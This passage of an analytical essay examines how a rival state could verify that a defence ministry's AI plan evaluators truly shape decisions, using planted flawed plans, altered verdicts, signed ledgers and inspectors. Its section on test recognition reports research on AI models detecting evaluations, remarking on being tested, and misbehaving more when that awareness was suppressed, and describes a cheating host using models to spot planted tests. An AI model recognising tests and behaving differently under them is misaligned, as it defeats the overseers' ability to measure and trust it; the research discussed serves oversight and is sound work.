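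Outsiders seldom have access to such conversations, because they are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public data can be used instead. The neighbour is in a worse position than most outsiders, since no public collection of defence ministry plans exists. It would need months of the host's real plans, which are secret.

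A copy also leaves out the officials. The inspectors could invite all five to take part in the replay, but the officials would know how the month had turned out, that no ship would sail, and that a foreigner was watching. An official who signed a risky plan in March because she was afraid of the minister has nothing to fear in the replay, and will probably reject the plan. The head of planning won't telephone, and there will be no order for the admirals to ignore.

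A replay can therefore show that an evaluator is able to catch bad plans, but hardly whether the ministry listens to it. The exception is a stage at which one program passes its verdict to another, with no person in between. Inspectors can change the verdict on the copy and see what the second program does. (They would also need proof that the copied systems are the ones in use.)

### Planting flawed plans

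A planted plan tests the evaluators and the officials together, in a real month with a real deadline. The plan has to be good apart from its flaw, because the officials turn down 59 plans out of 60 anyway, and rejecting a mediocre one would prove nothing.

A planter could make the month's strongest plan dangerous by altering one detail, such as the distance of the patrol line from the coast. In another month, the planter would make an equally small but harmless change to the strongest plan. If the ministry adopts the harmless version and stops the dangerous one, the flaw was probably the reason. Without the harmless version, a ministry that rejects everything unfamiliar would also pass the test.

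Suppose genuine chains stop 90% of dangerous planted plans and decorative ones stop 20%. (The working and decorative evaluators described earlier came to 86% and 14%.) The neighbour arranges for ten such plans, and the ministry stops nine. The likelihood ratio is

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) ÷ (0.2⁹ × 0.8) ≈ 95,000.

A neighbour that began 99% sure the evaluators were for show would end up 99.9% sure that they weren't. Probably no other evidence on this subject would be as strong.

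The result depends on the ministry not knowing which plans are planted. If a decorative ministry can recognise half of them, and treats those as a genuine ministry would, it stops 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%, or 55%, of the planted plans. The ratio is then (0.9 ÷ 0.55)⁹ × (0.1 ÷ 0.45), or about 19.

| Share of plants a decorative ministry recognises | Share it stops | How strongly nine out of ten favours "genuine" |
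|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 95,000 to 1 |
| A quarter | 37.5% | 420 to 1 |
| Half | 55% | 19 to 1 |
| Three quarters | 72.5% | 2.5 to 1 |
| All | 90% | 1 to 1 |

If the test results are 19 times as likely under a genuine chain as under a sham, the neighbour that began 99% sure of a sham would still put the chance of a genuine chain at only 16%. The test also depends on how well the planted plans and altered verdicts are disguised.

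More plants can make up for an imperfect disguise. If the ministry recognises half of them, each independently of the others, and stops 18 out of 20, the ratio is about 350. More plants don't help against a leak. If there is an even chance that somebody warns a decorative ministry about the whole batch, the ratio is about 2 with either 20 plants or 100, because a warned ministry is as likely as a genuine one to stop nine in ten. The neighbour should therefore worry more about who knows of the test than about how many plans to use.

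A host whose evaluator is only decorative could treat every suspicious plan as a possible plant, but each time it does this with a real plan, it gives up something it wanted. If it can't tell plants from real plans at all, it can pass only by stopping dangerous plans in general, which is what the neighbour wanted. The test is weakest when a single prize is very large. A ministry might behave well for years because of the plants and then take its chance on the islets.

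### How well AI models recognise tests

The ministry can show every plan to an AI model and ask whether the plan looks like a test, so it doesn't have to rely on its officials' instincts to find the planted ones.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best, and the companies have released more capable ones since.

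Those scores don't directly give the share of plants a model would spot. As a rough guide, if the ratings of tests and of real work follow two bell curves of the same width, and the host accepts false alarms on 10% of its real plans, a model at the bottom of the range would spot 39% of the plants and one at the top 67%. If nine out of ten plants were stopped, that would favour "genuine" by about 60 to 1 with the weaker model and 4 to 1 with the stronger. The records were mostly conversations and coding sessions, and planted military plans might be easier or harder to tell from real ones.

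Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit on what models notice, because a model may not consider whether it is being tested until somebody asks. The upper limit is the right figure for a host that means to cheat, since it will ask its models whether they are being tested. The risk for an honest host is that its evaluators notice a test unprompted and behave unusually well, so that the ministry overestimates its own safeguards. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's answer afterwards doesn't reveal whether it had noticed while it was working, so asking then isn't much help.

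A model's written answers aren't a reliable guide to whether it thinks it is being tested, either. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six models and found a pattern in each that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. In a separate check on 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it thought it was being tested. The internal pattern also did not reliably predict which answers contained such a sign.

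Developers and outside testers have already had to discard results because models said they were being tested. Anthropic did not publish full results from some extreme scenarios with Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often written that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a test of political flattery that its testers called "somewhat clumsy", said it would prefer that they were honest about what was happening. In early 2026 Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, examined Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no serious misconduct, but the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not consider the results good evidence.

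It is less clear whether models act on what they notice. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say it was in a test. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models hardly changed their behaviour when they remarked on a test. It also cites research that treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. The distinction matters less at the ministry, because a dishonest official can act once a model has recognised a test.

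The same research suggests that planters should avoid reusing old plants or writing new ones with a different model. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the share of one family of tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it recognised rose from 20% to 80% over a stage of training that used very similar material. Li and colleagues found that records from some companies' models looked more like real use to every judge, and that having another model rewrite the last nine messages of a conversation did not remove the difference. Changing a single number in a plan from the ministry's own proposers would leave fewer traces than writing a plan from scratch in the neighbour's capital.

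### Reversing or removing a verdict

Altering a verdict tests authority directly. Suppose the escalation evaluator has approved a plan that the officials are ready to sign, and somebody changes the approval to a rejection. In the earlier example, officials who listened to their evaluator dropped 95% of the plans it rejected, while the others dropped 15%. Each dropped plan therefore favours real authority by 6.3 to 1, and three in a row favour it by about 250 to 1. Turning approvals into rejections is also fairly safe, because the worst result is that the ministry loses a good plan. Turning a rejection into an approval could send ships somewhere they shouldn't go.

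An altered rejection needs an argument that is wrong but plausible. Without one, officials might notice that the report doesn't support the rejection and sign the plan anyway. They would be doing their job well, but they would look as though they had ignored the evaluator. In the movement experiments described above, the researchers similarly kept the reasoning sensible and reversed only the direction it led to, because a model might simply have copied the words "turn right" from the replaced text. At the ministry, it would be worth trying rejections both with and without an argument. If the officials drop a plan because of a rejection with no argument, the neighbour learns that they obey the evaluator without checking its reasons.

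An altered verdict may be fairly easy to disguise from another AI system. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models were only slightly able to detect edits to a chain of thought, and did no better with their own than with another model's. Officials who have read the same evaluator's reports for a year could be harder to fool.

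Removing an evaluator's verdict altogether can understate what the evaluator contributes, because other safeguards may catch the same errors. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested an AI assistant for business software in 25 scenarios, with all their safety layers on and with some off. With the layers on, the assistant completed 23 tasks and did nothing unsafe. With layers off, it completed 17, but the software's own permission checks caught most of the violations. Two errors got past those checks because the assistant had picked the wrong record for a change the user was allowed to make. Inspectors who switched off one layer and counted only the accidents might have decided that the layer hardly mattered.

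The ministry has the same problem when its three evaluators agree and the officials follow the majority. Zhao and colleagues' two-part measure is a reasonable answer. A tester reverses the escalation verdict once with the other two verdicts unchanged, and once with those two altered to disagree with each other. If the officials always follow the majority, the effect is 0 in the first test and 1 in the second, so the score is 0.5 and the evaluator no longer appears to lack influence.

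A host seems unlikely to let a rival plant plans or alter verdicts, because a rival that could alter verdicts inside the ministry could block any plan it disliked. The test also changes what it measures, because officials who learn that some of their reports were false will read later ones differently. They might check more carefully or stop believing the evaluator.

### Who could plant a plan in a rival's ministry

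Planting has a milder version of the same problem. The neighbour wants to control the test because the ministry may cheat, but the ministry can't let a hostile government feed plans to its navy. Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a related case in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which asks how one country could test another's AI models. The tester must have the right model, neither side's secrets may leak, and the test has to measure what it is meant to. Scher and Thiergart think engineers have nearly met the first two requirements in theory, though perhaps not on existing chips, and that the third needs substantial scientific progress.

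The two governments could use a **jointly sealed test set**. Each lists 50 flaws it would expect a careful ministry to catch and publishes a digital fingerprint of its list, a short code that changes if anyone edits the list. The ministry draws ten flaws by lot, without seeing them, and a sealed program inserts them into its strongest plans. At the end of the year, both governments open their lists and check each other's against the fingerprints, so neither can claim it had asked for something easier or harder. But the neighbour's list also shows the ministry what the neighbour fears.

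A neutral body could plant the plans and keep both sides' secrets. Scher and Thiergart discuss inspectors who live on site with limited contact with home, and data centres that both countries trust not to leak. They also suggest that two governments might trust an "evaluations bot" they had built together more easily than each other's staff. At the ministry, such a program could alter a plan, follow it through the process, and report only how many altered plans the officials had stopped. This depends on AI systems becoming reliable enough for the job and on hardware that a determined state can't open. Scher and Thiergart note that the secure mode on Nvidia's chips wasn't designed to withstand advanced physical attacks.

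Whoever plants the flawed plans, someone who knows about the test has to stop the ships if one gets through. Airport X-ray machines avoid this by projecting an image of a weapon onto a harmless bag, so nobody is in danger if the screener misses it. The ministry can't do the same with a signed order. The safest place for the person who knows is between the signature and the fleet, where a warning to the officials would come too late to affect their decision. A neutral officer in that post could open a sealed envelope each month, after the officials had signed, to find out whether to hold the order back.

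The host might prefer to run the trials itself and let the neighbour check some at random. Braga and colleagues propose something like the host's own trials for the Brazilian system. They would test a prototype in a simulated exercise, compare its recommendations with those of experts, and count how often hostile instructions hidden in its data got through. Scher and Thiergart would have a verifier repeat a portion of such tests. If the host ran 100 trials and falsified 20 of them, an auditor who repeated ten at random would pick at least one false result about 90% of the time.

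Inspectors can repeat a trial with the AI systems because the systems can start again from the same point. The five officials can't start again, and if inspectors attended a few trials in person, the officials would know which ones counted. The ministry could instead film every monthly meeting, seal the films, and let the neighbour choose at the end of the year which to open.

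## Whether the structure on show is the one that decides

If the neighbour plants flawed plans at the ministry and the officials stop nearly all of them, the neighbour has tested only the process the ministry agreed to expose. To be reassured by the result, the neighbour has to believe two claims. The accuracy claim is that the systems and officials on show work as the ministry declares. The completeness claim is that no undisclosed system or office makes the decisions. If the completeness claim is false, the ministry has a bypass channel, a route by which people make plans or carry them out without the declared evaluators and selectors.

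### Accuracy and completeness

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division for treaties that would limit states' use of large amounts of computing power. Inspectors would have to verify both that declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. A cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. If the neighbour's inspectors would catch 95% of false statements about the visible process but only 10% of bypass channels, a cheating ministry will build a bypass channel.

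Completeness is harder to verify because it is a negative claim about everything in the host's government that the inspectors haven't seen. No number of recorded orders can prove it, because a single ship sailing on an unrecorded order would disprove it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the challenges of checking AI agreements.

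*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment, developed for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, that let inspectors tell one type of missile from another by measuring neutrons. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for AI, and even if they did, it would measure only the systems the host showed them.

A good result on accuracy can make a bypass channel look more likely. Suppose the neighbour starts by assigning a 50% chance that the visible process is genuine and decides everything, a 30% chance that it is a sham, and a 20% chance that it is genuine but the decisions that matter are made elsewhere. The ministry then stops nine planted plans out of ten, which practically rules out the sham. This result was equally likely under the other two possibilities, so the odds between them stay at 50 to 20. The chance that the process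 decides everything rises to 71%, and the chance of a bypass channel rises from 20% to 29%.

A host with a bypass channel has good reasons to keep the visible process working, because it still needs sensible patrol plans and because staff who sincerely believe in the process make the best witnesses. The Soviet Union did something similar after it joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons. Its Biopreparat organisation did real civilian work, including on vaccines, and also provided cover for a huge weapons programme. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989.

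A failed search for a bypass channel is evidence that none exists only to the extent that the search would have found one. If the search had a 90% chance of detecting an existing channel, finding none would lower the neighbour's estimate that one exists from 29% to about 4%. If it had a 5% chance, the estimate would fall only to about 28%.

The reports on verifying AI agreements offer several kinds of check. The table gives their likely value at the ministry.

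| Check | What it could show | How ready it is | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the model | Which AI system produced a verdict | Limited versions exist, on chips that a strong state could probably hack | Any system that the host doesn't connect |
| Signed logs | That a verdict came before an order | The cryptography is ordinary, and linking it to ships is not | A decision made elsewhere and entered later |
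| Accounting for computing power | That no large AI project is hidden among known chips | Needs years of research | Small systems and human advisers |
| Inspectors on site | Who meets whom, and what the staff do | Ready, if the host consents | Meetings outside the building |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What insiders know | Ready, with uncertain results | Secrets that few people share |
| Intelligence | Almost anything, in principle | Already in use, with uncertain results | Whatever the host protects best |

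### Confirming what the visible parts did

The inspectors need to know that the escalation evaluator they tested is the one that scores real plans. Scher and Thiergart suggest running a model in a sealed part of the chip, where only code that both sides have approved can run, and confirming that it uses the same weights during testing and afterwards. The chip could also sign a certificate for each verdict, recording fingerprints of the model, the prompt and the plan that produced it. Baker and colleagues call this a workload certificate, and a limited version is already publicly available.

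Certificates are only as trustworthy as the chips that sign them. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. If today's AI chips prove too weak, a treaty covering all of them could require replacing millions, and replacing four million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The ministry is an easier case because three evaluators that read 60 plans a month need only a few machines, which the two states could build and examine together.

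A certificate shows what the evaluator concluded. To connect its verdict to what the ships did, the ministry could keep a signed ledger like the one *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests for AI companies' code. Each entry would contain the fingerprint of the previous one, so the officials' choice would refer to a particular verdict, and the order to the fleet to a particular choice. If the ministry sent the neighbour the latest fingerprint every evening, it could not later insert a verdict that nobody had given or backdate one.

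The ledger would expose a ministry that collected its verdicts after the ships had left. It wouldn't show whether officials had paid attention to them, and it can't stop people from making false entries. If the head of planning and the minister agree on a plan over dinner, staff can put it through the process the next morning. The evaluator will score it, the officials will sign it, and all the fingerprints will match.

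The neighbour can also check the ledger against the ships it observes. Its radar and satellites record 400 sailings in a year, and the ledger contains orders for 396. Some of the other four may have been rescues or clerical errors, but the neighbour can ask about each one. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the ledger is complete, because a fleet can hardly sail unseen through a strait that another country watches constantly. It doesn't detect decisions that people make elsewhere and then pass through the ledger. It also does little to reveal preparations on land, such as loading landing craft inside a shed.

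### Why computing power is the wrong thing to count

Much of the literature on verification focuses on AI chips, because they are physical objects that only a few companies make. Inspectors can locate the chips, ask what each data centre has been doing, and check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of the chips' available time. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that would measure power use. If a hidden job were running, the declared jobs would appear to run too slowly or use too much electricity. Inspectors could also rerun random parts of the declared jobs on computers they trusted.

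Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected verifiability to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period.

Even if the methods worked perfectly, the neighbour would gain little for its present purpose, because they are designed to detect large-scale use, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. An unseen system that only advises the minister needs far less. Suppose it writes 60 secret plans a month, with 200,000 words of drafting and reasoning for each, on a server with eight chips that produces 1,000 words a second. The month's work takes three hours and 20 minutes, or about 27 chip-hours. A declared data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours a month, so accounting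 that is accurate to within 1% could leave up to 72,000 chip-hours unexplained, enough to do the secret planner's monthly work more than 2,000 times.

A secret adviser needn't run on the hardware the rival is shown. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards out of its analysis. Some proposed controls deliberately leave room for small uses. Scher and Thiergart discuss cutting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips so that the groups can't join a large training run. Each group could still run a model normally to answer questions, which is all a secret adviser has to do.

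Baker and colleagues see one possible exception. If a model's weights existed only in encrypted form on chips that states monitored, inspectors might be able to track every use of the model, however small. This could stop the ministry from secretly consulting the most advanced model covered by an agreement. But the ministry could still consult an older model, one that anybody can download, or a human adviser such as a retired admiral.

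Accounting for computing power is relevant to another of the neighbour's worries, that the other state may be secretly training a much more powerful AI system that could give it a decisive advantage. The neighbour's willingness to wait depends partly on how likely it thinks this is. Large-scale use of computing power is the right thing to look for when checking for such training.

### Inspectors, insiders and spies

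Resident inspectors can notice things that nobody declared. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes something similar for the most advanced AI companies. An inspector based at the ministry would see whether officials look worried before a decision, and might learn that they all travel to the minister's country house on the last Friday of the month. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't yet exist.

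The host state decides where an inspector may go. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency needs the consent of the states it inspects, and that an equivalent agency for AI would have the same limitation. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which may not refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded one.

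Physical inspection also worked better for missiles because a missile has to leave the factory. Under the 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate, so they didn't need to understand everything inside. Inspectors outside a ministry could miss a decision because an official can remember it without carrying any record.

Whistleblowers are most useful when many people know a secret. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 model. If that many people knew about a violation, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 94%. For a secret arrangement between the minister and four others, it would be 5%. The crews who carry out a secret plan add little to that chance,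 because their orders look like any others and they can't tell where the decision was made.

Rewards might persuade more insiders to come forward. Scher cites an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family. But a ministry employee who reported to the neighbour would be helping a hostile state in a territorial dispute, and her colleagues would probably call it treason. She might be more willing to talk to a neutral body if both governments had publicly told their staff they wanted such reports.

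Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could reduce the number of people who know about a violation. If software drafts the secret plans, the minister doesn't need a secret planning staff. They mention that AI systems could be required to report violations, but a government that builds a bypass channel would presumably remove that feature first.

Spying is the one method that doesn't require the host's help, and it can pick up what is said at a private dinner. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. The neighbour was surely spying on the ministry before it was invited in. An inspection can make spying easier, because the neighbour's spies will know which conversations to compare with the official record. If an intercepted call in March mentions a plan that first appears in the ledger in April,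 the neighbour has evidence that decisions begin outside the ledger. It may be unable to say so without revealing how it heard the call.

### Emergencies and the time between visits

The rules may openly include a bypass channel. Almost every government lets somebody act alone in an emergency. The American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement, even though a large staff prepares and reviews the options beforehand. If the ministry follows its normal process for 119 months out of 120, but the minister acts alone in the month of a crisis, the declared structure plays no part in the decision that the neighbour feared.

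Emergency powers also tend to spread. Germany's constitution of 1919 let the president govern by decree when public order was in danger. In 1932 President Hindenburg issued about sixty decrees, while parliament passed five laws. An inspector who had read only the constitution's chapters on parliament would have misunderstood how Germany made its laws.

Speed is the usual reason for skipping review in an emergency. It is a good reason to skip the officials' deliberations, which normally take five days when there might be only six hours. But the evaluators can score 60 plans in minutes, so speed doesn't justify removing them. If the ministry's emergency rule removes the escalation evaluator as well, the neighbour should ask why.

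The two governments could agree on what counts as an emergency, how long the minister's powers last, and when the ministry must tell the neighbour that he has used them. Immediate notice would warn the neighbour of a possible attack, so it would be the most useful to the neighbour and the least acceptable to the host. Notice after 48 hours would be easier to accept, but the islets might already have been captured. Inspectors could also watch the ministry's crisis exercises to see whether anybody consults the evaluators when time is short, though a government that knows it is being watched may take more care than it would in a real crisis.

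The host can also change the structure after the inspectors leave, since replacing an AI evaluator takes only a minute. If inspectors visit on random days, about once a month on average, a ministry that has just changed its process has a 79% chance of getting through the next week without a visit. Daily certificates would reveal a change of model or prompt the next day. The neighbour would also notice a missing certificate the next day, but would have to decide whether it meant an attack or a broken cable.

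Some changes will be lawful. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states will probably prefer agreements they can leave, since their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that a state that can't leave is more likely to cheat. The neighbour should expect an exit clause and bargain over the length of notice. Six months' notice would give it time to prepare. It would also help with the type shift problem described earlier, because a new and more aggressive government would have to announce its withdrawal or start cheating.

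### What the host gives away

The host also has to consider what the neighbour can do with the information. Suppose the neighbour learns that the escalation evaluator adds two points to a plan's risk score whenever missile launchers leave their garrison, and that the officials drop any plan that scores above seven. The neighbour can then drive some launchers out whenever it wants the ministry to cancel a patrol. The launchers don't have to be loaded, and cheap decoys might work too.

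The neighbour could also use the criteria to predict the ministry's choices. With a copy of the evaluator and a year of decisions, it could test its own moves in advance. If building a coastguard post on a disputed rock leads to nothing stronger than a diplomatic protest in 95 trials out of 100, the neighbour may build it. A restrained host would therefore have made itself easier to push around, and it might not know whether its neighbour would take advantage. If the neighbour had the exact prompt, it could word its public statements to influence the evaluator that reads them.

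Some of this knowledge helps the host. The ministry wants the neighbour to know that a landing on the mainland would bring a full military response, since the threat works only if the neighbour has heard of it. The ministry could therefore show which actions would provoke it most and hide the evidence its evaluators use to detect them. But a neighbour that sees only the threats learns little about the host's restraint.

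Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to assure each state that the other is complying, but not so much that it threatens a state's security. Often no level of monitoring does both, so states go on arming even when an agreement would leave them both better off. They find this trade-off in Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors after the Gulf War, in the rivalry between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s, and in the Cold War. By their estimate, these contests account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over the past two centuries.

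The trade-off looks particularly bad in the ministry's case. Suppose the neighbour will relax only if it would catch at least half of all possible bypass channels, which would mean listening to the minister's calls and attending his private meetings. If the most access the ministry can safely allow would catch only a tenth, the two sides cannot reach an agreement on completeness. The accuracy claim needs less access, so they may be able to agree on that alone, though the neighbour would have to decide how useful that would be.

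### Structured transparency

Drexler's structured transparency could ease the trade-off by controlling what information leaves the inspection. *Security without Dystopia* lists measures states could combine, including limits on the number and type of questions, delays in releasing information, removal of identifying details, and permissions that several parties must grant together. AI systems could also search sensitive records inside a secure boundary and report only a narrow finding. Drexler notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar limits when they allowed on-site inspections of missile facilities but restricted their number and type.

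At the ministry, a sealed program could read all 60 plans, the verdicts, the choices and the ships' movements, and report each month whether every sailing followed from a plan that the escalation evaluator had passed. The neighbour would get twelve yes-or-no answers a year and never see a plan. Delaying each answer by three months would remove most of its remaining military value, but the neighbour could then use it only to judge the ministry's record.

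Software has an advantage over human inspectors here. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that both sides can read a program's code to confirm that it keeps nothing it doesn't need, which nobody can do with a person's memory. It describes a trial in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined ran code they had all inspected on data they kept private from one another. The trial used confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that keeps data secret while the chip works on it.

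Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. For state secrets he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides guard. The host would record fingerprints of its data at each decision and later bring the data to the centre, where the program would confirm that nothing had changed and then run the check. *defense favoured coordination design sketches* similarly proposes secure AI systems as intermediaries for information that is now too sensitive to bring to a negotiation.

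Drexler admits that large arrangements of this kind would be complex, could fail in more ways as they grew, and would have to earn the trust of all sides. A more basic limit is that the program can read only what somebody gives it. It can correctly report that every sailing followed the process without having access to the notes of the minister's dinner. Structured transparency makes it easier for a host to prove that the records it shows are accurate, but helps less in proving that they are complete.

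A sealed program could help somewhat if the host agreed to open more records because less would be revealed. A minister who would never let a foreign inspector read his diary might let the program compare it with the ledger and count the meetings that took place shortly before a change of plan. The neighbour would receive only the number, without names or subjects. If the number was high, the neighbour could use one of its few further questions to ask why. The minister could keep a second diary, but he would also have to stop his driver, guards and dinner guests from leaving records that didn't match.

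*total research transparency would be nice* describes the AI Futures team's "Plan A", a proposal for much greater openness in which countries would let each other see all their AI research. Complete openness removes the need to decide which documents to show, but countries could still work in secret. It seems more plausible for research than for defence planning, because a research result is still useful after a rival has read it, and a plan to defend the strait may not be.

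### Outside evaluators in AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to accept embedded third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. These companies compete with each other, hold valuable secrets and make decisions that outsiders have reason to fear, so the pledges are a partial precedent for letting a rival into the ministry.

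An embedded evaluator could learn how much authority evaluators really have, which tests of a finished model can't reveal. If a safety test goes badly in the week before a planned release, she can see whether the managers delay the release, repeat the test until it passes, or hold a meeting without the safety staff. In a related comparison, Scher thinks companies would accept supplying records on request more readily than full-time auditors, but that the records would provide weaker evidence.

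The precedent is weaker in other respects. The neighbour's inspector works for a government whose ships may one day fight the ministry's, whereas an outside evaluator isn't an enemy of the AI company, which can probably sue her if she leaks its secrets. The companies also accepted evaluators voluntarily, and a company that can choose its evaluators, limit their access or end the arrangement has some control over what they find. An evaluator who depends on her hosts for access may also become slower to criticise them.

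A neutral country could supply the ministry's resident inspector, which would reduce the risk of spying, and her reports could go to both governments. The companies could show how to write the terms, since they will have to settle which meetings an outsider may attend, whom she may question, what she may publish, and what happens if a company asks her to leave the room. If the ministry adopted similar terms in writing and listed the meetings at which officials may choose a plan, choosing one anywhere else would break a specific promise, and the inspector would know to ask about any listed meeting she had not attended.
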